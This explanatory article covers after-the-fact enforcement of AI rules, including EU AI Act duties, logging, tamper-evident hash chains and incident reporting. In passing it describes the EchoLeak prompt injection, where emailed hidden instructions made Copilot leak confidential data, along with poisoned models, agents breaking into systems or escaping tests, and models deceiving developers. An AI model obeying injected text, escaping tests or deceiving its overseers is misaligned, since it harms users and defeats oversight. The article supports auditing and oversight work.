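# Auditing and fining AI systems after the fact

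## What after-the-fact enforcement is and when it suits AI

Under after-the-fact (ex-post) enforcement, companies may build, sell and use an artificial intelligence (AI) system without first asking permission. A public authority or a court later reviews what the system did and penalises whoever broke a rule or caused harm. The alternative is ex-ante control, under which a company must pass a test or win approval before anyone may use the system. Many bodies of law combine the two. Traffic law, for example, requires people to get a licence before they drive and fines them if they speed.

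An audit here means that someone who did not build an AI system checks the system, its records or its maker against a stated rule. A fine is money an offender pays to the state for breaking a rule, while damages go to the person harmed. A company can owe a fine even if nobody was harmed, for instance for failing to keep records, and it can owe damages to a customer without any authority having investigated it.

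### A lender, a vendor and a developer

In an invented example, a lender with a yearly turnover of €1 billion uses an AI system to screen 100,000 loan applications a year. It bought the system from a vendor with a turnover of €200 million. The vendor built the system on a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task and that other companies build their own products on. That model comes from a developer with a turnover of €20 billion.

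The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026, defines terms for these roles. In *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. So the vendor is the provider of the loan system, the developer is the provider of the model, and the lender is the deployer. A lender that commissioned the system and ran it under its own name would also be a provider. The term "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors and a few others in the chain.

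Suppose the loan system treats gaps in employment as a sign that an applicant will not repay, and wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants a year, one in every hundred. Each of them takes a more expensive loan elsewhere and loses €2,000, so the harm comes to €2 million a year. The vendor could have found and fixed the fault with €300,000 of extra testing. Should an official have examined the system before it received any applications, or is it enough that somebody pays afterwards?

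### Shavell's four considerations

The classic treatment of that choice is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983), a working paper by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, that the Journal of Legal Studies published in 1984. It compares liability, under which people who cause harm must pay for it, with safety regulation, under which an authority constrains the risky activity directly. Shavell argues that the better method depends on whether the authority or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might never face a suit, and what each method costs to administer.

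A public authority imposes fines for AI, as with regulation, but does so after the event, as with liability. This matters for the loan system, where there is a good case for enforcing after the event but a poor one for waiting until the victims sue.

First, enforcement after the fact requires officials to know less than setting rules in advance does. Shavell's (2008) dictionary article *liability for accidents* sets out the reasoning in a small model. An injurer spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident *p*(*x*) falls as *x* rises, and an accident causes harm *h*. The best *x* for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. An injurer who must pay *h* after every accident faces the same sum, and so chooses that *x* without being told to. The court needs to observe only the harm. An authority that prescribed *x* in advance would have to know how much safety each euro buys, which the vendor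 of a loan system is much better placed to know. A vendor that expected to pay €2 million would spend the €300,000 on testing even if no official knew that such a test existed.

After-the-fact enforcement still depends on somebody noticing the harm. Shavell pointed out that liability draws on what victims know. It works well when they naturally see how the harm came about, but regulation may do better when finding out takes effort by the state. A person refused a loan sees only the refusal. The European Commission's *AI Act* page justifies the law partly on the grounds that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged. For the loan system, then, what each party knows is a reason to leave the design to the vendor and have the state look for the harm.

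A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, is a harder case. Its developer surely knows more about it than a ministry does, but may not know *p*(*x*) either. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated risk lists and compliance procedures cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once people use a system. That counts against relying on tests beforehand, but it also somewhat weakens the threat of having to pay afterwards, since a company cannot weigh a risk it has not thought of. On balance, the developer's greater knowledge still favours enforcement after the fact, but only weakly.

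The two cases differ more sharply in whether the companies could pay for the harm. The loan system's €2 million of harm is 0.2% of the lender's turnover and 1% of the vendor's, so either could pay it. A frontier model might contribute to a harm larger than everything its developer owns, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that even large firms can be judgment-proof, meaning too poor to compensate their victims in full. The threat of paying afterwards is too weak to deter harms of that size, so the case for control beforehand is stronger.

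Private liability fails for the loan system because injurers can escape suit. If *q* is the probability that the injurer pays, the expected payment is *q* times *h*. If one victim in fifty sues and wins, the companies expect to pay €40,000 for €2 million of harm, and spending €300,000 on testing no longer makes business sense. The share who sue and win may be even lower, because a loss of €2,000 rarely justifies hiring a lawyer. Shavell described the extreme case, in which a suit costs more than the harm and nobody sues, even where care costing a hundredth of the harm would have prevented it.

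A public authority changes this calculation because it can ask for the records of all 100,000 decisions, find a pattern that no single applicant could see, and act on behalf of 1,000 people at once. The chance that a violator escapes liability is therefore a reason for public enforcement of the loan rules, but it does not by itself justify intervening before the sale. The case for control beforehand is stronger with a frontier model, because the harm may pass through other companies' products and through users who hide their identity, and an authority may have as much trouble as a victim in tracing it.

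The best argument for enforcing rules after harm occurs is that it costs less to administer. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, compared regulation with the negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if they took less care than the court's standard. In his example, a restaurant fire does $100,000 of harm, and a $2,000 sprinkler system cuts the long-run risk of a fire from 4% to 1%. The system prevents $3,000 of expected harm, so it is worth installing. Checking for sprinklers costs $500, which a regulator would spend on every restaurant it inspects. A court checks only after a fire. Since the prospect of paying $100,000 has already persuaded owners to install sprinklers, only 1% of restaurants have a fire, and the expected cost of checking is $5 per restaurant.

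Random inspections narrow the gap but don't close it. As more owners comply, fires and court cases become rarer, but the inspector has to keep visiting at the same rate or owners will stop complying. In the example, regulation stops being worthwhile once a check costs more than $1,000, whereas a court's inquiry can cost up to $100,000 and still be worthwhile. An inquiry that follows harm can therefore be much more thorough than a check on everybody.

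The $5 figure generously assumes that courts and inspectors never err, that every harm leads to a suit, and that injurers can pay. Shavell made these assumptions to isolate one factor, and concluded that society should generally keep regulation alongside the negligence rule, because some injurers cannot pay and causation can be hard to prove. He also reports that a number of estimates put the administrative cost of lawsuits at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

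For loan systems, after-the-fact enforcement probably still saves at least some money compared with examining every system before use. Many lenders use software, most of it may do no harm, and an authority that follows up complaints and suspicious figures spends nothing on the rest. The saving matters much less for frontier models. Few companies can build them, and examining every one before release would cost a lot per model but little compared with the harm at stake.

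The loan system is therefore a good candidate for checks after the fact, provided that a public authority carries them out. The case for acting beforehand is stronger for the frontier model, but how much stronger depends on how likely one thinks a very large harm is, which Shavell's framework cannot settle. Shavell saw a similar split in existing law and thought it broadly rational, with liability as the main control on ordinary accidents and direct regulation for serious hazards to health or the environment. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), showed that neither method is necessarily enough on its own and that using both is often better.

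### What legislators gain and give up by waiting

Besides costing less, enforcement after the fact lets regulators base rules on harm that people have observed. Anyone drafting an approval test for loan software would have had to guess that employment gaps would cause trouble. After one bad case, the authority can look for the same fault at every other lender. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* treats this ability to learn from observed harm as the main reason to give after-the-fact enforcement more attention than scholars have. Waiting also spares harmless uses. The European Commission estimates that most AI systems pose limited or no risk, so requiring a permit for each would burden thousands of products to catch a few harmful ones.

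The main argument against after-the-fact enforcement is that it comes too late for the first victims. If an authority needs three years to discover the fault in the loan system, 3,000 people will already have paid too much for their loans, and a fine does not repay them. Fines that the European Commission collects from AI companies under the 2026 amendment go into the EU's general budget. Borrowers can claim damages only by suing, which few of them will do. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) summarises the work of the legal scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski, who argue that rules made in advance allow a collective say in how companies design AI systems and can prevent harm instead of only compensating for it. Scherer adds that the difficulty of controlling an AI system once it exists does not make its development any harder to regulate beforehand.

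How serious this objection is depends on the harm. Late compensation can make up for most of what a refused borrower lost, but it can't make up for a death. For fatal harms, the argument for waiting depends on the claim that no test would have caught the danger anyway.

### How the EU divides the work

The AI Act combines both kinds of control. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, describes four tiers: banned uses, high-risk uses, uses that require transparency, and minimal-risk uses. The Commission lists credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan as a high-risk use.

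Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For some systems, the assessment is done by an independent organisation called a "notified body", which a member state's notifying authority designates. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, outside assessment currently concerns only biometric systems, such as remote identification by face, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act. The vendor of the loan system therefore assesses its own product and declares that it complies. Somebody may test that declaration later, but no outsider has to examine the system before the lender starts using it.

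The market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems already on the EU market, does the later testing. It can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Marcelin noted that a separate authority may do this work for financial institutions, so the lender may answer to a financial supervisor it already deals with.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities cannot enforce the rules for those models. The 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office sole charge of two groups of AI systems. The first group is systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and for certain systems that financial institutions provide. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

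In the invented case, the vendor and the developer are independent of each other, so a national authority supervises the vendor and the lender, and the AI Office supervises the developer. If the vendor belonged to the developer's group, the AI Office would supervise the vendor too, but the national authority would still supervise the lender because it is an outside customer. One faulty loan decision can therefore involve two enforcers, each of which sees only part of the chain.

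Much depends on whether member states have set up their half of this arrangement. They had to name their authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. By Marcelin's count, the Commission's list showed contact points for eight of the 27 in March 2026. Marcelin also reported researchers' concern that such a decentralised design could lead to uneven enforcement.

### When the rules start to bite

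The Act's outright bans took effect first, eight of the nine in February 2025, according to the European Commission. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* gives that date for the most advanced models. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

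High-risk systems will fall under the EU rules later than legislators first planned. The amendment moved the date for stand-alone systems, which the National Law Review says include those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems inside products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. In the United States, California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed their own laws for large frontier developers.

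Under the new European date, a high-risk system already on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on sale or into service. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. In the invented case, the vendor first sells its system in 2028, so the rules apply in full. If it had sold a single copy in November 2027 and left the design unchanged, it could keep selling the same system to new lenders without meeting the rules.

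## Keeping records that can prove what an AI system did

An authority investigating the loan system in 2030 will examine decisions made months or years earlier. Each refused applicant has a letter and little else. To establish anything more, the authority must rely on what the lender, the vendor and the developer recorded at the time, mainly in logs, the records a system automatically makes of its inputs, outputs and actions. Companies often record too little. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists missing logs and poor documentation among the main obstacles to auditing AI, and reports that developers tend to treat documentation as slow and optional.

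### What an investigator needs

An investigator looking into a single refused loan wants to know which facts the system received, what it returned and whether a person changed the result. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by calling software tools. If the vendor adds one that fetches bank statements and writes to applicants, the investigator has to trace each step, since any of them may have gone wrong.

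*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) matches each kind of record to the causes it can be used to test. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on an attacked agent should contain. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how fast it disappears. The table combines their lists of what to keep and adds the questions each record leaves unanswered.

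| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and full context, including retrieved documents and earlier messages | What information the system had, including any instruction an attacker hid in it | Which part of it decided the outcome |
| System instructions | What the vendor or lender told the system to do | Whether the system followed them |
| Reasoning trace | That the system wrote down a plan or a false assumption | Whether that reasoning produced the answer |
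| Outputs | What the system recommended or wrote | Whether anybody acted on it |
| Tool calls, with the responses | What the agent tried to do, and what came back | Effects that the tool did not report |
| Model version and settings | Which model ran, and under what conditions | Why it behaved as it did |
| Change history | What the company altered before the fault appeared | Whether the alteration caused the fault |
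| Human interventions | That somebody using a given account approved or overrode a result | What that person read or understood |

The full context of a request is the most important thing to record, and it is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logs it. In 2025, for example, researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could email hidden instructions to a user, and Copilot would pass on confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues observe that the public notices describe what happened, not why Copilot obeyed. To find out why, an outsider would need the email, the intermediate prompts and outputs, the reasoning trace and the history of Microsoft's defences.

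Researchers disagree about whether to keep reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Ezell's and Pustozerova's groups want companies to keep them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for a log that exposes tampering, deliberately leaves them out because they vary between model versions, raise privacy and intellectual-property problems, and are sometimes covered by contracts that forbid logging them. Ezell's group concedes that a model's stated reasoning does not always match what produced its answer. It seems best to keep traces where contracts allow, but to use them only as leads. If a trace mentions an employment gap, for example, an investigator can test whether the gap affected the decision.

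Records of human approval can also mislead. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log contains a click in the chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions holds no approval for that recipient and attachment. The click proves only that somebody using the account pressed a button. An approval on the permission server would prove more, but it still wouldn't show what the person understood. Timestamps help a little, because they can show that a loan officer who confirmed 400 refusals in an hour spent an average of nine seconds on each.

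No single company holds all of this. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm using another company's AI assistant, which starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the prompts, the retrieved documents and the tool calls. The model's provider has the training data and can trace the fault to poisoned examples with high confidence. The regulator starts with only the outputs, and by the time it investigates, the provider has updated the model. The developer usually holds the evidence that lasts longest, while the evidence closest to the harm is soon lost. An authority investigating the loan system should therefore secure the lender's logs before arguing with the developer about access to the model.

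### Why a rerun may not repeat the event

An authority that has the application and the software can reproduce a traditional credit score by running the application through the software again, because the score comes from a fixed formula. This may not work for a system built on a general-purpose model, which can give a different answer each time.

Such a model writes its answer piece by piece, computing a probability for every possible next piece and usually drawing one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely piece. Suppose the loan system refuses an applicant in 30% of runs. A single rerun would approve the applicant 70% of the time, and ten reruns would contain no refusal about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). A lender acting in good faith could therefore show an inspector an approval even though the system had refused the real applicant.

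Storing the random seed, the number from which software generates its random draws, makes a rerun more likely to match the original output but may not ensure that it does. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that agents' outputs are not reproducible bit for bit on the hardware that runs them. It therefore proposes a guarantee that covers what a system logged at the time, not what a rerun would produce.

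The model may also have changed, since a provider can update or retire it without telling customers. A version name in the log helps only if the same model still runs under that name. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact version, settings and retrieved data behind it. The AI Act doesn't yet define such attestation.

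Outside data also changes. If the system consulted a credit file on the day of the application, the same query a year later may return different debts. The lender can avoid this problem by saving the original response. For larger sources, Pustozerova and colleagues propose recording a version number, or keeping a full copy if the source has no versions or the agent can alter it.

If these items have been stored, rerunning the system is a good test of what it tends to do. An investigator can run the same file 1,000 times with the employment gap and 1,000 times without it, and compare the refusal rates. The investigator still needs the log to prove what happened to one applicant on a particular day.

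### What the AI Act makes companies keep

For high-risk systems such as the loan system, the AI Act divides record-keeping between the company that builds the system and the company that uses it.

| Article | Who | Duty | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Vendor | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Vendor | Keep the technical documentation available to authorities | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
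| 19 | Vendor | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| 26 | Lender | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |

Article 12 requires logs that make it possible to identify risky situations and trace how the system functioned, but it specifies little about their contents. Pustozerova's group notes that the Act prescribes no fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or delegated tasks. Technical standards might supply the detail, but Zhao and colleagues report that in September 2026 the international logging standard was still a final draft and the European one was awaiting approval. Until the standards are finished, a lender that logs little more than the time, the application number and the result can at least argue that it complies.

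Six months is short compared with the time it takes to notice a hidden fault. If the authority takes three years to find the fault in the loan system, a lender that deletes its logs after six months will have logs for only about 500 of the 3,000 people it wrongly refused. Actual lenders may have to keep logs for longer, because the Act treats a financial institution's logs as part of the records required by financial services law, which can set longer periods. An employer that screens job applicants has no such second rule. Pustozerova's group raises the same worry about attackers who corrupt an agent gradually, since the logs of the first steps may be gone before anyone recognises the attack.

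The mismatch is worse for the developer. The Commission has five years to fine the provider of a general-purpose model, ten times as long as logs must be kept. Articles 12, 19 and 26 also cover high-risk systems, not the models inside them. In the fourth year of a case, the Commission might have the developer's documentation but no record of what the model did at any lender.

Storage costs hardly justify such short periods. A loan decision with its context might take 50 kB, so the lender's 100,000 decisions come to 5 GB a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Records of agent runs are larger because they include documents and tool responses. A million runs at 5 MB each take up 5 TB a year, or 25 TB over five years. At an assumed €20 per terabyte per month, storing 25 TB costs €6,000 a year. Backups, security and search software add to that, but a company that runs a million agent tasks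 a year can probably afford the total.

### How chained hashes expose an edited log

A company that keeps a log for five years can edit it at any point in that time. The usual safeguard is a hash, a short code that software computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character changes the hash. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it.

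In a toy version that can be checked by hand, the lender computes each entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 31, adding the applicant's credit score and keeping the last three digits. Suppose the lender approves scores of 50 and above, and logs three decisions.

| Entry | Previous fingerprint | Score | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | 62 | 062 |
| 2 | 062 | 58 | 980 |
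| 3 | 980 | 71 | 451 |

The second applicant scores 58 but is refused by mistake. Somebody at the lender later changes the 58 to 48 to make the refusal look correct. An auditor then checks the chain.

1. For entry 1, the auditor computes 0 × 31 + 62 and gets 062, which matches the fingerprint that entry 2 contains.
2. For entry 2, the auditor computes 62 × 31 + 48 = 1,970 and gets 970.
3. Entry 3 contains 980 as the previous fingerprint. The mismatch exposes the edit.
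4. A more careful forger would also replace the 980 in entry 3 with 970. Entry 3's own fingerprint then becomes 970 × 31 + 71 = 30,141, or 141, where it used to be 451.
5. If the authority received the number 451 on the day of the decision, it detects this forgery too. If nobody outside the lender holds that number, the rewritten chain passes every check.

A forger could easily find another score that gives the same toy fingerprint, but this is practically impossible with the hash functions that real systems use. The last step of the example also applies to real systems, so a chain needs a checkpoint held by someone else.

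Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their checkpoints on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can rewrite. Their recorder groups events into batches and publishes only a 32-byte hash for each, which depends on the whole batch and the batch before it. In their tests, the full system caught every edit, deletion, reordering and duplicate history, with no false alarms. It added 512 bytes and about 48 millionths of a second per event, and publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. If each loan decision counts as one event, the lender would add about 51 MB to its 5 GB a year. Anyone who takes over the recorder can still rewrite whatever it has logged since the last checkpoint, so publishing more often leaves fewer events exposed.

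The lender probably doesn't need the blockchain. Bindschaedler's group accepts that a time-stamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties can agree in advance on whom to trust. A lender and its supervisor should be able to agree on that.

### Entries that were false or missing from the start

A hash chain protects an entry only after the system has written it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a coding agent by modifying its harness, the software that runs the agent and writes its log. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain passed as valid in all 28 runs.

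Omissions also happen by accident. The same researchers ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, as released. When the model requested several actions in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, and the resulting logs looked complete. Such gaps were much rarer across the whole study, in which 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

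Careful reading often fails to reveal that a log has been altered. When Dai's group altered one item in each of 115 logs, an AI model that rarely raised false alarms spotted 49% of the alterations, and panels of human readers spotted 37%. None of the 16 agent frameworks the group examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Zhao and colleagues prove that no better seal can help. An agent that sends two approved emails and logs both produces the same log as one that also sends an unapproved third email and leaves it out. No test of the log alone can tell the two cases apart, however many signatures the log carries. They conclude that one unapproved email is enough to refute the claim that a person approved every email, but an auditor can confirm the claim only with a record from somebody else that would have captured every email.

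Dai's group tested such a record by keeping a separate ledger of the messages between the harness and the model and comparing it with the harness's log. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. The ledger was independent of the harness because the researchers controlled it. It would be much weaker evidence if the vendor ran both.

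Other organisations may already hold records that can be checked against the loan system's log. Suppose the lender's log contains 99,400 decisions for the year, but the credit bureau received 100,000 enquiries from the lender. The authority then knows that up to 600 decisions may be missing, and which applicants to ask about. For agents, *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should sign a receipt, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a component that must sign and record every request an agent makes using a user's credentials. The component also emits a signed signal at intervals, so an administrator who switches it off leaves a provable gap. The gap shows when the component was off but not what the agent did during that time, and the component does not record actions that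 need no credentials, such as editing a local file.

### Privacy and zero-retention contracts

A complete log also contains sensitive data. A loan file lists the applicant's income and debts, and an agent with access to email may copy much of an inbox into its context. EU data protection law bars companies from keeping more personal data than they need. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, warn that limiting data in this way can leave too little detail to trace an incident. Removing names only partly protects people's privacy, because attackers can sometimes recover identities from the remaining data.

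Some business customers want their AI supplier to keep no records. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, both OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which the company stores no inputs or outputs unless the law requires it. By default, Anthropic kept them for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules.

A zero-retention contract between the vendor and the developer wouldn't stop the lender from keeping its own log, but it would remove a second copy that an authority could check that log against. In the runs where Dai's group compared the model provider's stored copy of every call with the researchers' ledger, the two matched byte for byte.

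As a compromise, Ezell's group suggests keeping complete logs for a short default period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. They would keep logs longer from the start where mistakes are more likely or more serious, such as when agents help people make financial decisions, and would allow zero retention only for carefully chosen customers. An extension doesn't help if nobody has noticed the fault, so the longer initial period matters more for the loan system.

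Other compromises limit who can read the log. Bindschaedler's design keeps only hashes and basic details in the chain and encrypts the contents with a different key for each event. An investigator who needs three events out of 1,000 receives three keys. The protection weakens if a court compels the company to hand over the key for a whole batch. Because the contents are stored outside the chain, a company could also delete an old loan file without breaking the chain, but it would then have only the hash to show.

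The same idea might preserve some of the benefit of a second witness under zero retention. If the developer kept only a hash of each request and answer, it would hold no readable customer data, but an authority could still check the lender's log against the hashes. Zhao's group makes the related suggestion that a second record should contain only the fields needed to settle the claim. These schemes make the conflict with privacy manageable but can't remove it, because an authority looking for a pattern across 100,000 refusals needs to read a large share of them.

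### Why a company may prefer poor records

Some companies also have a reason to keep poor records deliberately. Suppose the authority investigates one loan system in five, and the fine for the vendor's fault is €5 million. The authority proves the breach in 90% of its investigations when the logs are good and in 10% when they are poor. The expected penalty, which is the chance of being found and penalised multiplied by the fine, is 0.2 × 0.9 × €5 million = €900,000 with good logs and €100,000 with poor ones. Testing that would remove the fault costs €300,000, so it saves the vendor money only if the logs are good. The vendor's cheapest option is to keep poor logs, skip the testing and accept the €100,000 expected penalty.

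Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, analyse this choice in a model. A vendor picks a level of auditability *t*, meaning how easily others can check its system, and an amount of effort *e* to reduce harm. Customers buy only if *t* reaches a required minimum. Each customer then decides how much to monitor, *m*. The chance of harm is *θ* − *e*, where *θ* is the chance if the vendor makes no effort. The chance that usable evidence emerges is 1 − exp(−*αt* − *βm*), where *α* and *β* measure how much auditability and monitoring contribute. For a penalty of size *F*, the vendor therefore expects to pay

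*F* × (*θ* − *e*) × (1 − exp(−*αt* − *βm*)).

Extra auditability above the minimum costs money, raises this expected payment and wins no additional sales, so the vendor provides only the minimum. It may then make too little effort to reduce harm, because it expects to escape part of the penalty. The problem is worse when switching suppliers is expensive, because customers who can't credibly threaten to leave have little use for evidence and so monitor less.

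In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing, and the best outcome for society is zero. With a minimum auditability of 0.2 and high switching costs, the vendor reduces the chance of harm only to 0.37. Lower switching costs bring it down to 0.27, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. Raising the minimum from 0.2 to 0.5 in the same equations, with switching costs still high, gives about 0.19, roughly half of 0.37, with no increase in the fine. Burnat and Davidson chose the values for illustration, so the direction of these effects matters more than their size.

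The weakest assumption is probably that buyers care about auditability only up to the minimum. A lender that fears being fined itself might pay more for a system with good logs, because it could use them to prove that the vendor was at fault, though lenders who prefer not to know would behave as the model predicts.

### Fines for missing records and adverse inferences

In Burnat and Davidson's model, the vendor can't sell a system that falls below the required minimum, so the model doesn't cover companies that break the record-keeping rule itself. The obvious response is a separate fine for missing records. An authority can establish that a log is missing far more easily than it can prove why a system refused somebody.

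In the loan example, honest testing costs €300,000. A lender that skips testing and keeps poor records faces €100,000 in expected penalties, plus a one-in-five chance of a fine for missing records. That fine therefore has to exceed €1 million before honest testing is cheaper (0.2 × €1 million + €100,000 = €300,000). If the authority asked every lender for a sample of its logs each year, it would detect nearly all missing logs, and a fine of a little over €200,000 would be enough. Routine requests for samples also seem much cheaper than full investigations.

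The fine for missing records has to scale with what the company saves by hiding the breach. If removing the fault cost €800,000, the fine would need to exceed €3.5 million at the original inspection rate. With a low fixed fine, a company could save money by hiding the breach and paying the fine. The fine also doesn't address logs that look complete but are false, so the second witness is still necessary.

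An adverse inference is a harsher remedy. The authority or court assumes that the missing record would have counted against whoever should have kept it, much as EU product liability law lets a court presume a defect when a defendant withholds evidence. In the example, this would raise the chance of proving a breach when logs are poor from 10% towards 90%, and no separate fine would be needed to remove the reward for keeping them that way.

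Companies also lose logs innocently. Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which a firm loses one hour of permission records while moving its storage, leaving no record of approval for an email from that hour. They argue that it would be wrong to call this a breach, because the approval may have existed. The auditor should report the lost log as a record-keeping failure and leave undecided whether the email was approved.

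Inferring guilt from missing logs is less reliable when accidental losses are more common. Suppose ten of 100 lenders broke the lending rules, and eight of those ten destroyed their logs. If two of the 90 innocent lenders lost theirs by accident, eight of the ten lenders with missing logs are guilty. If nine innocent lenders lost theirs, only eight of 17 are guilty, and the inference is wrong more often than right. Accidents are rarer, and the inference is safer, when lenders have a clear duty to keep logs and backups are cheap.

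A fine for the missing log therefore seems the better default, because it punishes something the authority can prove. The inference is easier to defend when the circumstances point to intent, for example when a lender deletes its logs a week after the authority asks for them, or when the recorder stops only during the disputed transactions. The inference should also apply only to the company that controlled the record. Otherwise a lender could delete its own logs and leave the vendor to answer for what they might have contained.

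## Learning that a rule was broken or harm was done

An authority can use good logs only if it knows whose logs to ask for. It can learn of a problem from the company's own report, a complaint by somebody affected, an insider, or an inspection that officials start themselves. Any of these could miss the fault in the loan system. The vendor may not have noticed it, a refused applicant sees only a letter, an analyst who spotted the pattern may fear losing their job, and the inspectors may have visited another lender.

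| Route | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own report | Events visible only from inside, such as an agent escaping a test | Faults the company hasn't noticed or doesn't consider serious |
| Complaints | Harm that people can see and connect to an AI system | Harm spread thinly over people who can't compare notes |
| Whistleblowers | Skipped tests and deliberate concealment | Faults that nobody inside knows about |
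| Unprompted inspection | Missing documents and patterns across many decisions | Rare events, and systems the authority doesn't know exist |

Companies need outsiders even to learn about their own failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Authorities have relied on outsiders too. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the public learned about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems from independent researchers, the AI firms' announcements, the breached companies, and government testers. Several jurisdictions already required incident reports by then, so the brief takes the fact that the news came from these sources as a sign of important gaps in the rules.

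### Reporting duties and deadlines

Four sets of rules matter most for the companies in the loan example and for frontier developers. The European rules use the term "serious incident", and the American ones use "critical safety incident".

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the market surveillance authority (or the AI Office, for systems it supervises) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
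| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer, outside a test for this, in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
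| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developer, to the state | Same as California | 72 hours |

The text of Article 73 comes from the European Commission's *Article 73* page, and Sidhu's group describes the American triggers. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. A developer that signs the code has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary. For serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) allows 15 days. The developer must then update its report at least every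 four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final version within 60 days after that.

Under Article 73, a provider may send an incomplete first report, so it can't easily excuse a delay by saying it is still investigating. It must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Without that rule, a vendor could remove the employment-gap fault on Monday and report it on Friday, leaving investigators to examine the repaired system.

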